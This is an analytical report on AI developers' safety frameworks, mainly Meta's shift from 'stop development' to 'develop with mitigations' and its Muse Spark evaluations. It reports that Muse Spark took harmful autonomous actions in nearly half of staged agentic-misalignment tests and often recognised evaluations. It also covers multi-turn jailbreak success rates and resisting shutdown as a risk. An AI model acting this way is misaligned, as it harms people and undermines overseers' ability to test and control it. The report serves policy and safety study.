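# Halting AI development or deploying with mitigations when capability thresholds are crossed

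## What do "stop" and "deploy with mitigations" mean in a developer's safety policy?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the first such policy, Anthropic (2023) described catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Most frameworks concentrate on help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

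Each company has to decide in advance what it will do when a model turns out to be capable of contributing to such a catastrophe. It can promise to stop, which means either not training the model further or not releasing it to the public. Or it can promise to continue with mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use or guarding it against theft. In the published policies, the two promises are much more alike than they sound, because nearly every promise to stop lapses once adequate mitigations exist.

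### Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, building on a scheme that the researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) were developing. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a description of dangerous capabilities with a set of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models for which it could not yet comply with the safeguards. It wrote that it aimed to make the use of more capable models safe, not to prohibit them, so the pause served to ensure that the safeguards came first.

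OpenAI followed in December 2023. According to Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), OpenAI's original framework called for scoring models from "low" to "critical" after mitigations. OpenAI would deploy only models scored "medium" or below and would develop further only those scored "high" or below.

Governments then took up the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a common set of voluntary promises. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Under the text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It then develops and deploys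 further only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

That sentence covers development as well as release, so it is broader than several frameworks that companies later wrote. But it is conditional, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. In a statement in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment as a promise to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe", which is a fair reading of the text. Some signatories have not met even the basic duty to publish a framework by early 2025. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI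 Safety Policies* still listed six without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

### How an if-then rule works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional rule. As the Carnegie Endowment puts it, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. For example, a model might be able to advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer would then have to ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from the deployed model, and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

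To apply the rule, a developer first evaluates the model to estimate its uplift, the extra ability it gives someone compared with the tools that person would otherwise have. If 5 novices in 100 complete a hard laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 20 in 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use laboratory tasks with harmless organisms or, far more often, sets of questions in chemistry and biology.

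The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability described in the framework that requires a specified response. Because tests are imprecise and models improve between them, the comparison needs a safety margin. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model reached the level of real concern.

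The response follows, and the 2023 policy spelled it out in unusual detail:

- If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write a better test, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
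- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Three of these four branches lead back to training. Only the last contemplates losing the model for good.

Safety policies usually pair a capability threshold with a risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the two as applying in sequence. The capability threshold identifies a capability that could enable extreme harm in a model without extra safeguards. The risk threshold concerns residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For example, one of xAI's criteria for deployment is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. The share of restricted questions that the model still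 answers is a crude measure of residual risk.

Developers must also decide what to measure the risk against. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from competitors' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second such model may add little risk, even if both are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one. Anthropic recognized this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a race to the bottom.

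### Four decisions, not one

"Stop" can mean halting one or more of further training, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems), limited release to chosen outsiders, and general release, depending on which of these the threshold governs.

A model can do harm even if it is never released to the public, because someone could steal its weights or it could escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore distinguished the risks of possessing a powerful model from the risks of using one. It tied training to its security measures, and it tied use, both inside and outside the company, to a further set of protections.

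Internal deployment is the easiest decision for a policy to leave vague. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no commitment to pause development and no clear statement of whether "deployment" includes Amazon's own use. Google DeepMind's policy is more specific. Its staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and an internal body must approve it. For models that pose a misuse risk, approval must come before external deployment. For models that could accelerate AI research, it must also come before large-scale internal deployment, which makes sense because such a model would do that research in the developer's own laboratory.

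Limited release lets a developer give a dangerous capability to people with a good use for it. The 2023 Anthropic policy gave the example of vetted cancer researchers who need biological abilities that the company would withhold from everyone else. General release covers two quite different acts: offering a model through a public interface (an API), where the developer can still monitor and cut off users, and publishing its weights, after which anyone can copy it and strip out the safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the difference into a simple formula:

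$$E[H_r] = s_r \times E[H]$$

Here $E[H]$ is the expected harm with the model behind a public API, $E[H_r]$ is the expected harm under release condition $r$, and $s_r$ is a multiplier for exposure. The multiplier is 1 for a public API, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. The paper's values for $s_r$ are illustrative assumptions, and a single multiplier is a strong simplification. But if something like it holds, capability measurements alone cannot settle which kinds of release are acceptable.

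Companies treat the two decisions separately. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, restricts a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protections against misuse, and pauses further development of capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and counts nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. The count predates the changes that Anthropic and Meta made in 2026, and it includes weak commitments, such as NVIDIA's mention of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

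A developer can also halt one piece of training and continue another, which lets it keep gathering safety evidence that a complete stop would cut off. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI said the smaller runs were meant to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (whether its models behave as intended) before it proceeded with the large one.

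### From a ban to release with safeguards

The strictest possible response to crossing a capability threshold is a ban that no safeguard can lift. None of the company clauses that METR collected goes that far. The closest proposal in public debate is from the activist group PauseAI, which, as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* notes, has called for an international treaty to pause development everywhere.

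| Response | What stops | What lets work continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional ban | All development of the model | Nothing the developer can show | None among the twelve frameworks |
| Halt commitment | Further training, and usually release | Safeguards that meet the required standard | Microsoft pauses development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up with the risk |
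| Release hold | Release to outside users | Safeguards adequate for release | Amazon withholds a model until it has appropriate safeguards |
| Mitigated deployment | Nothing, provided the safeguards pass review | A judgement that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough | Google DeepMind releases a model after approving its safety case |

The commitments to stop in these policies are conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. OpenAI's rule for its Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Meta's 2025 framework called for a stop if the company could not mitigate the risk. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said that if its models passed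 certain benchmark scores before it had adequate evaluations for dangerous capabilities, it would stop until the evaluations were ready.

Some conditions let a developer relax its commitments rather than end a halt. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that later versions of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that Anthropic's commitments had been conditional in principle even before February 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment altogether.

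In practice, halting and mitigating differ in what a developer must show before work continues. Under a halt commitment, work stops until the people who want to resume it produce the safeguards, so the halt has no end date if nobody knows how to build them. Under mitigated deployment, training can continue while engineers build the safeguards, and the evidence for them is due at release. Two companies with opposite-sounding policies would therefore act alike if both had convincing safeguards ready when a model crossed the threshold, but not if the safeguards were late or the evidence for them was poor. Under either policy, the developer usually judges whether the safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept residual risk.

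### When a developer can no longer say "our model can't do that"

For the first years of safety frameworks this difference had little effect, because developers could argue that their models lacked the dangerous capabilities. In 2023 Anthropic reported that tests on a model similar to Claude 2 had put it below the next safety level. This inability argument is comparatively easy to make. Carnegie Endowment explains that evaluations mostly use tasks easier than the real one, on the reasoning that a model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser on weapons. As a shortcut, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model known to be below it.

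As long as the argument holds, the condition in the if-then rule isn't met, so a company that would halt and a company that would mitigate behave identically. This was part of the appeal of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment recommended as a compromise between people who thought the dangerous capabilities might be imminent and people who doubted they would ever come. For the doubters, the rule might require little more than some testing.

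Passing an easy test for a dangerous capability does not prove that a model is dangerous, but it removes a reason for thinking the model is safe. A harder test cannot settle the matter for certain either, because, as Anthropic acknowledged, nobody can put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. A developer may therefore have to act when it can no longer rule out the capability, which can be well before it can show that the model has it.

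OpenAI reached this point in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, but it paused the activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

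From that point on, a developer needs evidence that determined users cannot get around the model's refusals, that thieves cannot steal its weights, and that the developer's own staff would notice if it misbehaved. This is harder to show than a poor score on a biology test. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible" at the time, and a year later the Carnegie Endowment still called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem with no guaranteed date for a solution. If the evidence stays weak, a company that has committed to halting must keep its training run stopped, while a company that deploys with mitigations must decide how weak the evidence can be.

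## What did Meta promise to stop, and what does its policy say now?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, labeled the top level of its 2025 framework "stop development". In April 2026 it changed that label to "develop with mitigations". The change is a retreat in some respects, but the 2025 promise was much narrower than its label, and the 2026 policy still forbids some development.

Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and presented its Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025, as consistent with them (Meta, 2025). At the time, Meta was publishing its models' weights and intended to continue, so a mistake at release would have been hard to undo.

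### The three levels of the 2025 framework

Meta started by listing six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it wrote threat scenarios describing how a model could help bring it about. For example, one outcome was the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for that outcome, a small group of such people succeeds at complex laboratory work.

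Meta then sorted models into three levels:

- **Critical, "stop development".** The model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment. Only a small number of experts may have access to the model.
- **High, "do not release".** The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out. Access is limited to a core research team.
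- **Moderate, "release".** The model gives no significant uplift.

Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant uplift" because it considered the science of evaluation too weak to support one. It left the judgement to its experts and the final approval to senior decision-makers.

### What was to follow a Critical finding

Meta undertook to pause development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. It would then go through four steps:

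a. Implement mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate levels, as far as possible.

b. Carry out a threat-modelling exercise to see whether other barriers still stand between the scenario and the catastrophe.

c. If there are other barriers, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios, test the model again and assign it to the level that now fits.

d. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations, and do not develop the model further until adequate ones "have been identified".

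Step c allows a model to leave the Critical level without being changed. Suppose a model could guide an untrained group through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, but Meta's experts found that the group still could not spread the agent effectively. Meta would write a new scenario about spreading the agent and test the model on it. If the model could not help with that step, it could move down to High.

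This is partly reasonable, because each scenario covered only one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, and a model that helps with one part does not make the catastrophe possible if another part is still out of reach. But the people looking for remaining barriers would work for Meta, whose own training run was on hold, and Meta set no limit on how often they could add a scenario.

Only step d is a stop in the ordinary sense. Even there, Meta promised to wait only until it had identified adequate mitigations, not until it had built and tested them.

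### Why few models could have triggered the stop

Three phrases in the definition of Critical did most to narrow it.

The first was "uniquely enable", which Meta defined as being an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model counted as Critical if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this is the most permissive form of marginal risk, because it excuses any developer that reaches the capability second, when the scenario could occur with a rival's model instead.

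Meta also limited the framework to "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that nobody could already bring about with existing tools. By 2025 those tools included other companies' AI models, so an outcome could drop out of the framework if one of those models had already made it possible.

The table's definition of Critical also required that the risk "cannot be mitigated", so a model with a dangerous ability that Meta could control was never Critical, however dangerous the ability. Elsewhere Meta made this a separate condition, promising to stop if a model had reached Critical and its risk could not be mitigated. Meta would stop in the same cases under either wording, but the table's version leaves a gap. A model that enables a threat scenario but whose risk Meta can mitigate isn't Critical, and it isn't High either, because High covers only models that enable no scenario. Presumably Meta would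 have added safeguards until the model counted as Moderate.

Finally, the risk had to be impossible to mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". Outsiders can strip the safeguards from published weights, so the same model could be Critical as an open release but not as a hosted service. Meta could therefore avoid stopping by changing its release plan.

The High level was also less final than its label suggests. It told Meta to implement mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate levels, and Meta could release models at the Moderate level. Meta also described its thresholds in general as restricting development or release "until risks can be mitigated". The natural reading is a hold on release that ends when the safeguards work, which is very close to mitigated deployment, although one passage reads like a flat refusal to release a High model externally.

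### The 2026 framework, line by line

In the introduction to the 2025 version of its framework, Meta promised to "stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1" for a Critical model whose risk could not be mitigated. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026 in its change log. Its introduction has the same sentence without the words "stop development and".

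| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Response to Critical | Stop development until Meta has identified adequate mitigations | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels"; deploy only if validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
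| Test for High | Significant uplift towards a scenario, without enabling one | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if validated mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Access to a Critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| What "net new" is measured against | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
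| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |

Meta softened the responses but made the tests easier to trigger. A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, which is a much lower bar than being necessary for the outcome. Meta kept "uniquely enable" only in the deployment part of the Critical definition.

Meta also changed the baseline, which may matter as much as the new test. It now compares its model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's dangerous model no longer makes Meta's own look harmless. The framework isn't quite consistent about this, because under its definition of an uplift study, the comparison group still has access to existing AI models.

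Meta also relaxed the scenarios. In 2025 the main cyberattack scenario required a model to automate the whole break-in to a fully patched network with state-of-the-art defences. In 2026 the model only has to contribute substantially to breaking into a network with defences typical of its kind, although the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The policy also covers more models. In 2025 Meta's glossary limited "frontier AI" to models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. The 2026 definition includes any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as well as models likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a risk area.

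Meta's 2025 definition of Critical referred to the proposed deployment, but the 2026 definition also covers harm that could occur before release. A model is now also Critical if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario while Meta is still training it or building the software that lets it use tools. For chemical and biological risks, Meta mentions theft of the weights, use inside the company and the model acting on its own.

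Loss of control, the new risk area, means that humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for failures in two things that people rely on to keep control, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it while it works, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that might follow. A model moves to the second of two assessment stages if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. Meta then gives it harder tests, such as research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company.

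### What the new policy still forbids

Under the 2026 table, Meta may continue developing a Critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". The table does not define "acceptable", so on its own this rule would leave the decision almost entirely to Meta's judgement.

The text after the table is stricter. There Meta commits to continue development only if its risk assessments are complete and it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also says that the security a Critical model needs, with very few people able to access the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". If Meta followed this passage, it would have to halt development until its safeguards worked. In one respect this is more demanding than the 2025 promise, which let Meta resume once it had identified adequate mitigations.

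The 2026 policy still contains a commitment to halt, under a label that suggests the opposite, but the commitment is less dependable than before. Meta dropped the four steps and the pause that was to begin as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario. The framework also doesn't resolve a conflict between the table and the paragraph below it. Executives who wanted to keep training a model with unproven safeguards could cite "acceptable levels" in the table, while a critic inside the company could cite the paragraph.

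### Who decides, and what "commercially practicable" limits

In 2025 an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. The 2026 version gives this role to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. They assign a model to its level, decide whether it needs more testing or safeguards, and approve its deployment. They also confirm changes to the framework. Employees can report violations confidentially and without fear of retaliation, but the reports go to these two people as well as to an internal governance office. The board of directors oversees compliance.

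Naming the positions makes it clear whom to hold responsible but doesn't add an independent check. Meta consults outside experts only where it considers that appropriate, and they can't block a decision.

Both versions also limit Meta's promise to protect a Critical model against theft to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This qualification applies to the security measures, not to the 2025 promise to stop or the safeguards a model needs before deployment. Oddly, it appears only at the Critical level. At the High level, Meta promises to protect the weights without mentioning cost, so on a literal reading, Meta could cite cost to justify weaker security only for the most dangerous models.

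The wording may mean only that nobody can guarantee protection against the most capable thieves. Still, if a Critical model were stolen, it would effectively be released without any safeguards.

### How Meta applied the policy to its Muse models

Meta first applied the new rules to Muse Spark, which it released in the same week as the framework. Muse Spark was the first of a new family of models and ran the company's Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates it High for chemical and biological risks before mitigations and "moderate or lower" for cybersecurity and loss of control.

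Meta rated Muse Spark High because it could no longer rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, though it did not claim that the model would enable one. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It also did well on tests of the steps that usually hold up an attacker, scoring 66.7% on those for chemical threats, 50.0% for biological threats and 92.0% for carrying out an attack.

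Meta then added safeguards and rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods for signs of a threat. It kept the full list of safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers. Before the general launch, it tried early versions on a small percentage of users, with the chemical and biological safeguards already active.

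The best public evidence for these safeguards is a test called BioTIER, which measures how often a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's framework gave, as an example of an acceptable result, refusals or safe responses at least 80% of the time, or 40% under typical attempts to trick the model. Without such attempts, Muse Spark reached 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison somewhat favors Meta, because it tested its own model with the product's safeguards in place but tested the others through programming interfaces, without the extra protections of their consumer apps.

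Muse Spark was weaker against determined attackers. On a test of requests that break Meta's general content rules, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that a high refusal rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how well a model resists determined attackers. It doesn't show that the biological safeguards failed, because the test was not specific to weapons and Meta ran it without the product's outer safeguards. Meta also concentrated its tests and safeguards on known weapons. It believed that the model might pose similar risks with novel biological agents, but it put off a full assessment of the model's help with them until a future deployment called for one.

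The 2025 framework probably would not have kept Muse Spark off the market. Meta ran the same attacker tests on three open-weight models, and one of them scored at least as high as Muse Spark, with 56.3% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an attack. With such a model already in circulation, it would have been hard to argue that a scenario could not occur without "this particular model". Muse Spark would most likely have been rated High, and Meta could have released it once safeguards had lowered the risk.

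Muse Spark came closer to exceeding a limit in the loss-of-control tests. In the framework, Meta gave two examples of acceptable scores for models capable enough to need the check: at least 40% on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged situations where it acts on its own. Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK and 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment. Meta may well have known the second score when it chose the limit, since the framework and the model came out in the same week. The 50% limit is also lenient, given that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0%. Meta argued that Muse Spark was not capable enough for these tendencies to be dangerous, and that the Meta AI assistant did not yet let it act that independently.

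Apollo Research, an outside testing group, also found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations as such more often than any model Apollo had tested before. The ratings depend on tests that are less reliable if a model behaves well because it has noticed it is being evaluated. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

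Outside evidence supported the low cybersecurity rating. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model could handle individual attack techniques but could not complete a full attack from beginning to end. Three months later, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), Meta could not rule out that the new version reached the High level in cybersecurity before mitigations. The new version solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench test at the first attempt, up from 65.4%.

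Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 anyway, and more widely than before, because outside developers could now build their own agents on it. Meta relied on refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. It reported that attempts to get help with catastrophic cyberattacks succeeded 3.9% of the time on Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 18.1% on GPT-5.5 and 20.1% on Claude Opus 4.8. The new version was also much harder to trick in general, and its Agentic Misalignment score fell to 1.1%. Mitigated deployment worked here as Meta intended, in that the company responded to a more dangerous model and a higher rating by adding safeguards and releasing it.

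None of these assessments rated a model Critical, the level at which Meta dropped the word "stop". They test the rules for High, where the two frameworks differ least, so they provide little evidence of what Meta would do with a Critical model.

### The delay that Zuckerberg described

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had postponed Muse by several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). ETV Bharat describes Muse as a model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent.

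The timing affects how much weight to give this, because Zuckerberg was arguing that no joint slowdown was necessary, just after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down. Infobae reports that Zuckerberg said Meta had not asked everyone else to go first and had simply delayed the product as part of its daily work. He believed each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, because people will not want agents that don't do what they ask. He also pointed to the legal liability companies face if their models cause harm.

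If the account is accurate, Meta gave up several months of sales even though no published threshold required it to, which is some evidence that ordinary commercial caution can lead a company to delay a release. But the account is Meta's own, published after the fact in the middle of an argument. Zuckerberg described a delayed launch, not a halt in development. He did not connect the delay to a level in the framework or describe what the company had found, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta spent those months on catastrophic risks or on the ordinary security problems of a product that acts on people's behalf.

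### Meta's reasons for the change

Meta has given reasons for many parts of the new framework, but not for dropping "stop development". In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published on 8 April, Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". It cited the wider range of risks, stronger deployment decisions and the new safety reports, but did not mention the old label. The change log does record that Critical went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and that every level now permits work to proceed with sufficient mitigations. It gives no reason for the change, even though Meta promises in the same document to publish a justification when it updates the framework.

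One can make a reasonable case for Meta. The 2025 stop applied only to a model that nobody could make safe and that did something no other model could do, and such a model might never have existed. The 2026 version applies to more models and at an earlier stage, covers harm during development, and requires Meta to publish its evidence. On this view, Meta replaced a dramatic promise that it would almost never have had to keep with a modest one that applies to nearly every release, and Muse Spark's High rating is evidence that the new test works.

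The case against the change is that under the old promise, though it was narrow, employees and the public knew that work would stop if safeguards failed. Under the new policy, work will proceed if safeguards succeed, and an executive whose company wants to ship the model decides whether they have. A lower threshold gives little protection if the same two officials who assign a model to High can declare it moderate again before launch, partly on the strength of safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect.

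I find both readings of the text fair, but they apply to different levels.

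## How do developers define their thresholds, and what follows at each?

In its frameworks, Meta defines thresholds by starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to what a model would have to contribute to them. Other developers start from the model's abilities, and a few try to estimate the risk itself. This choice determines what a company has to measure before its policy requires it to act.

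### Capability, outcome and estimated risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, or can help someone do. The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are capability thresholds covering three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. According to METR, one of the start-up Magic's thresholds is numerical, and a model crosses it by making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws in software.

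Capability thresholds let a developer test a model before anyone outside the company has used it, without guessing how many people would misuse it. OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, its advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by experts.

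OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better tools or prompts may later reveal more. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, says the company has treated some models as above a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

An outcome-based threshold describes the harm a model would help cause. Meta's threat scenarios work this way, and the biological threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly does too: a model reaches it if its help adds expected harm "at severe scale". Starting from the harm keeps a company from reacting to skills that are impressive but harmless. But nobody can observe the harm in a test, so the developer has to judge what other obstacles an attacker would face, which depends on the attackers and the world around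 them as much as on the model.

AI research is an exception, because a developer can observe the outcome in its own laboratory. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds applies once people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Anthropic sets a similar threshold at double the earlier rate of progress, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold, the equivalent of two normal years of compound growth.

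Observing an outcome is easier than forecasting it, but it gives a later warning, and the cause is hard to isolate. For example, progress might hold steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing its threshold, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met by either a capability or an outcome. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by letting the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

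A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe the harm may be. A simple version of the calculation would be:

$$\Delta R = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times H$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the expected harm that the model adds in a year. $N$ is the number of people who attempt an attack that year, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are each person's chances of success with and without the model, and $H$ is the average harm from a successful attack. As an invented example, suppose 10 people try each year, the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 90 expected deaths a year. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the estimate would range from 9 to 900 deaths.

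Capability tests help estimate only the difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$, and even there the evidence is indirect. To apply a risk threshold, a developer must also estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do, and there is very little data on either. But a risk threshold is defined in terms of what people care about. A company can use it to compare a cyber risk with a biological one, and it accounts for safeguards, since a good safeguard lowers $p_1$. A company that sets a capability threshold at useful help for novices has presumably decided that the resulting risk is too high, but outsiders can't see what risk it had in mind.

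OpenAI now estimates the severity and probability of several kinds of risk, but it does not publish the probability of a catastrophe that it would accept, and neither do Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not set a numerical probability either, and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

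These three companies identify a dangerous model by its capabilities, but they decide whether to release it based on its risk. The release decision is more important, yet they can't measure risk as reliably as capabilities. This approach is probably the best they can do with current methods.

### Which harms count at all

OpenAI sets thresholds only for harms that pass five filters:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
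- **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm would mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

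In a footnote, OpenAI says that Meta's 2025 framework partly informed these criteria. The closest match is "net new", which Meta also required.

When OpenAI introduced the filters in April 2025, it dropped political persuasion from its list of tracked risks because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through rules on how people may use its products. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires classified information. It put a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown on the same list because it thought its account of how that would lead to harm was not yet mature enough.

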